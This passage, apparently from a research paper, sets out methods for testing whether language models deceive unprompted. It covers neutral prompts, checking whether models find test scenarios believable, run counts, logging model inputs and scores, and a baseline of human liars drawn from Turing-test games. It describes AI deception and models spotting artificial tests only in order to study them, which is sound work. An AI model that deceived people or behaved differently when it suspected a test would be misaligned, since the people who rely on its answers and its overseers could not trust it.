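A test of a model's propensity to deceive must use a prompt that does not ask for deception, permit it or suggest how to do it. The prompt can describe a task in which a lie would help and let the model decide whether to tell one. Researchers should also check whether the model finds the situation believable. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect to see various prompts in real use, the larger and newer models generally found most of the MASK scenarios implausible.

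Unprompted deception may be rare, so a test for it needs many runs. If a model deceives once in 100 runs on average, researchers need about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, the model may have learned the strategy from its training text. That matters much less to people who have to rely on the model's answers than to those asking whether the aim is the model's own.

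Experimenters should save all the text the model had been given at each point, its scores for the possible answers, and the settings used to choose between them. Asking the model later what it believed is a poor substitute, because the question changes the text the model responds to.

Finally, the test needs a baseline of people who are lying too. Turing's man–woman game had one, since the man was also an impostor. In Jones and Bergen's games only the machine had to pretend, so GPT-4.5's win rate does not show whether it deceives better than a person would. RogueAI could add this baseline by having a person type the guilty suspect's answers in some games.
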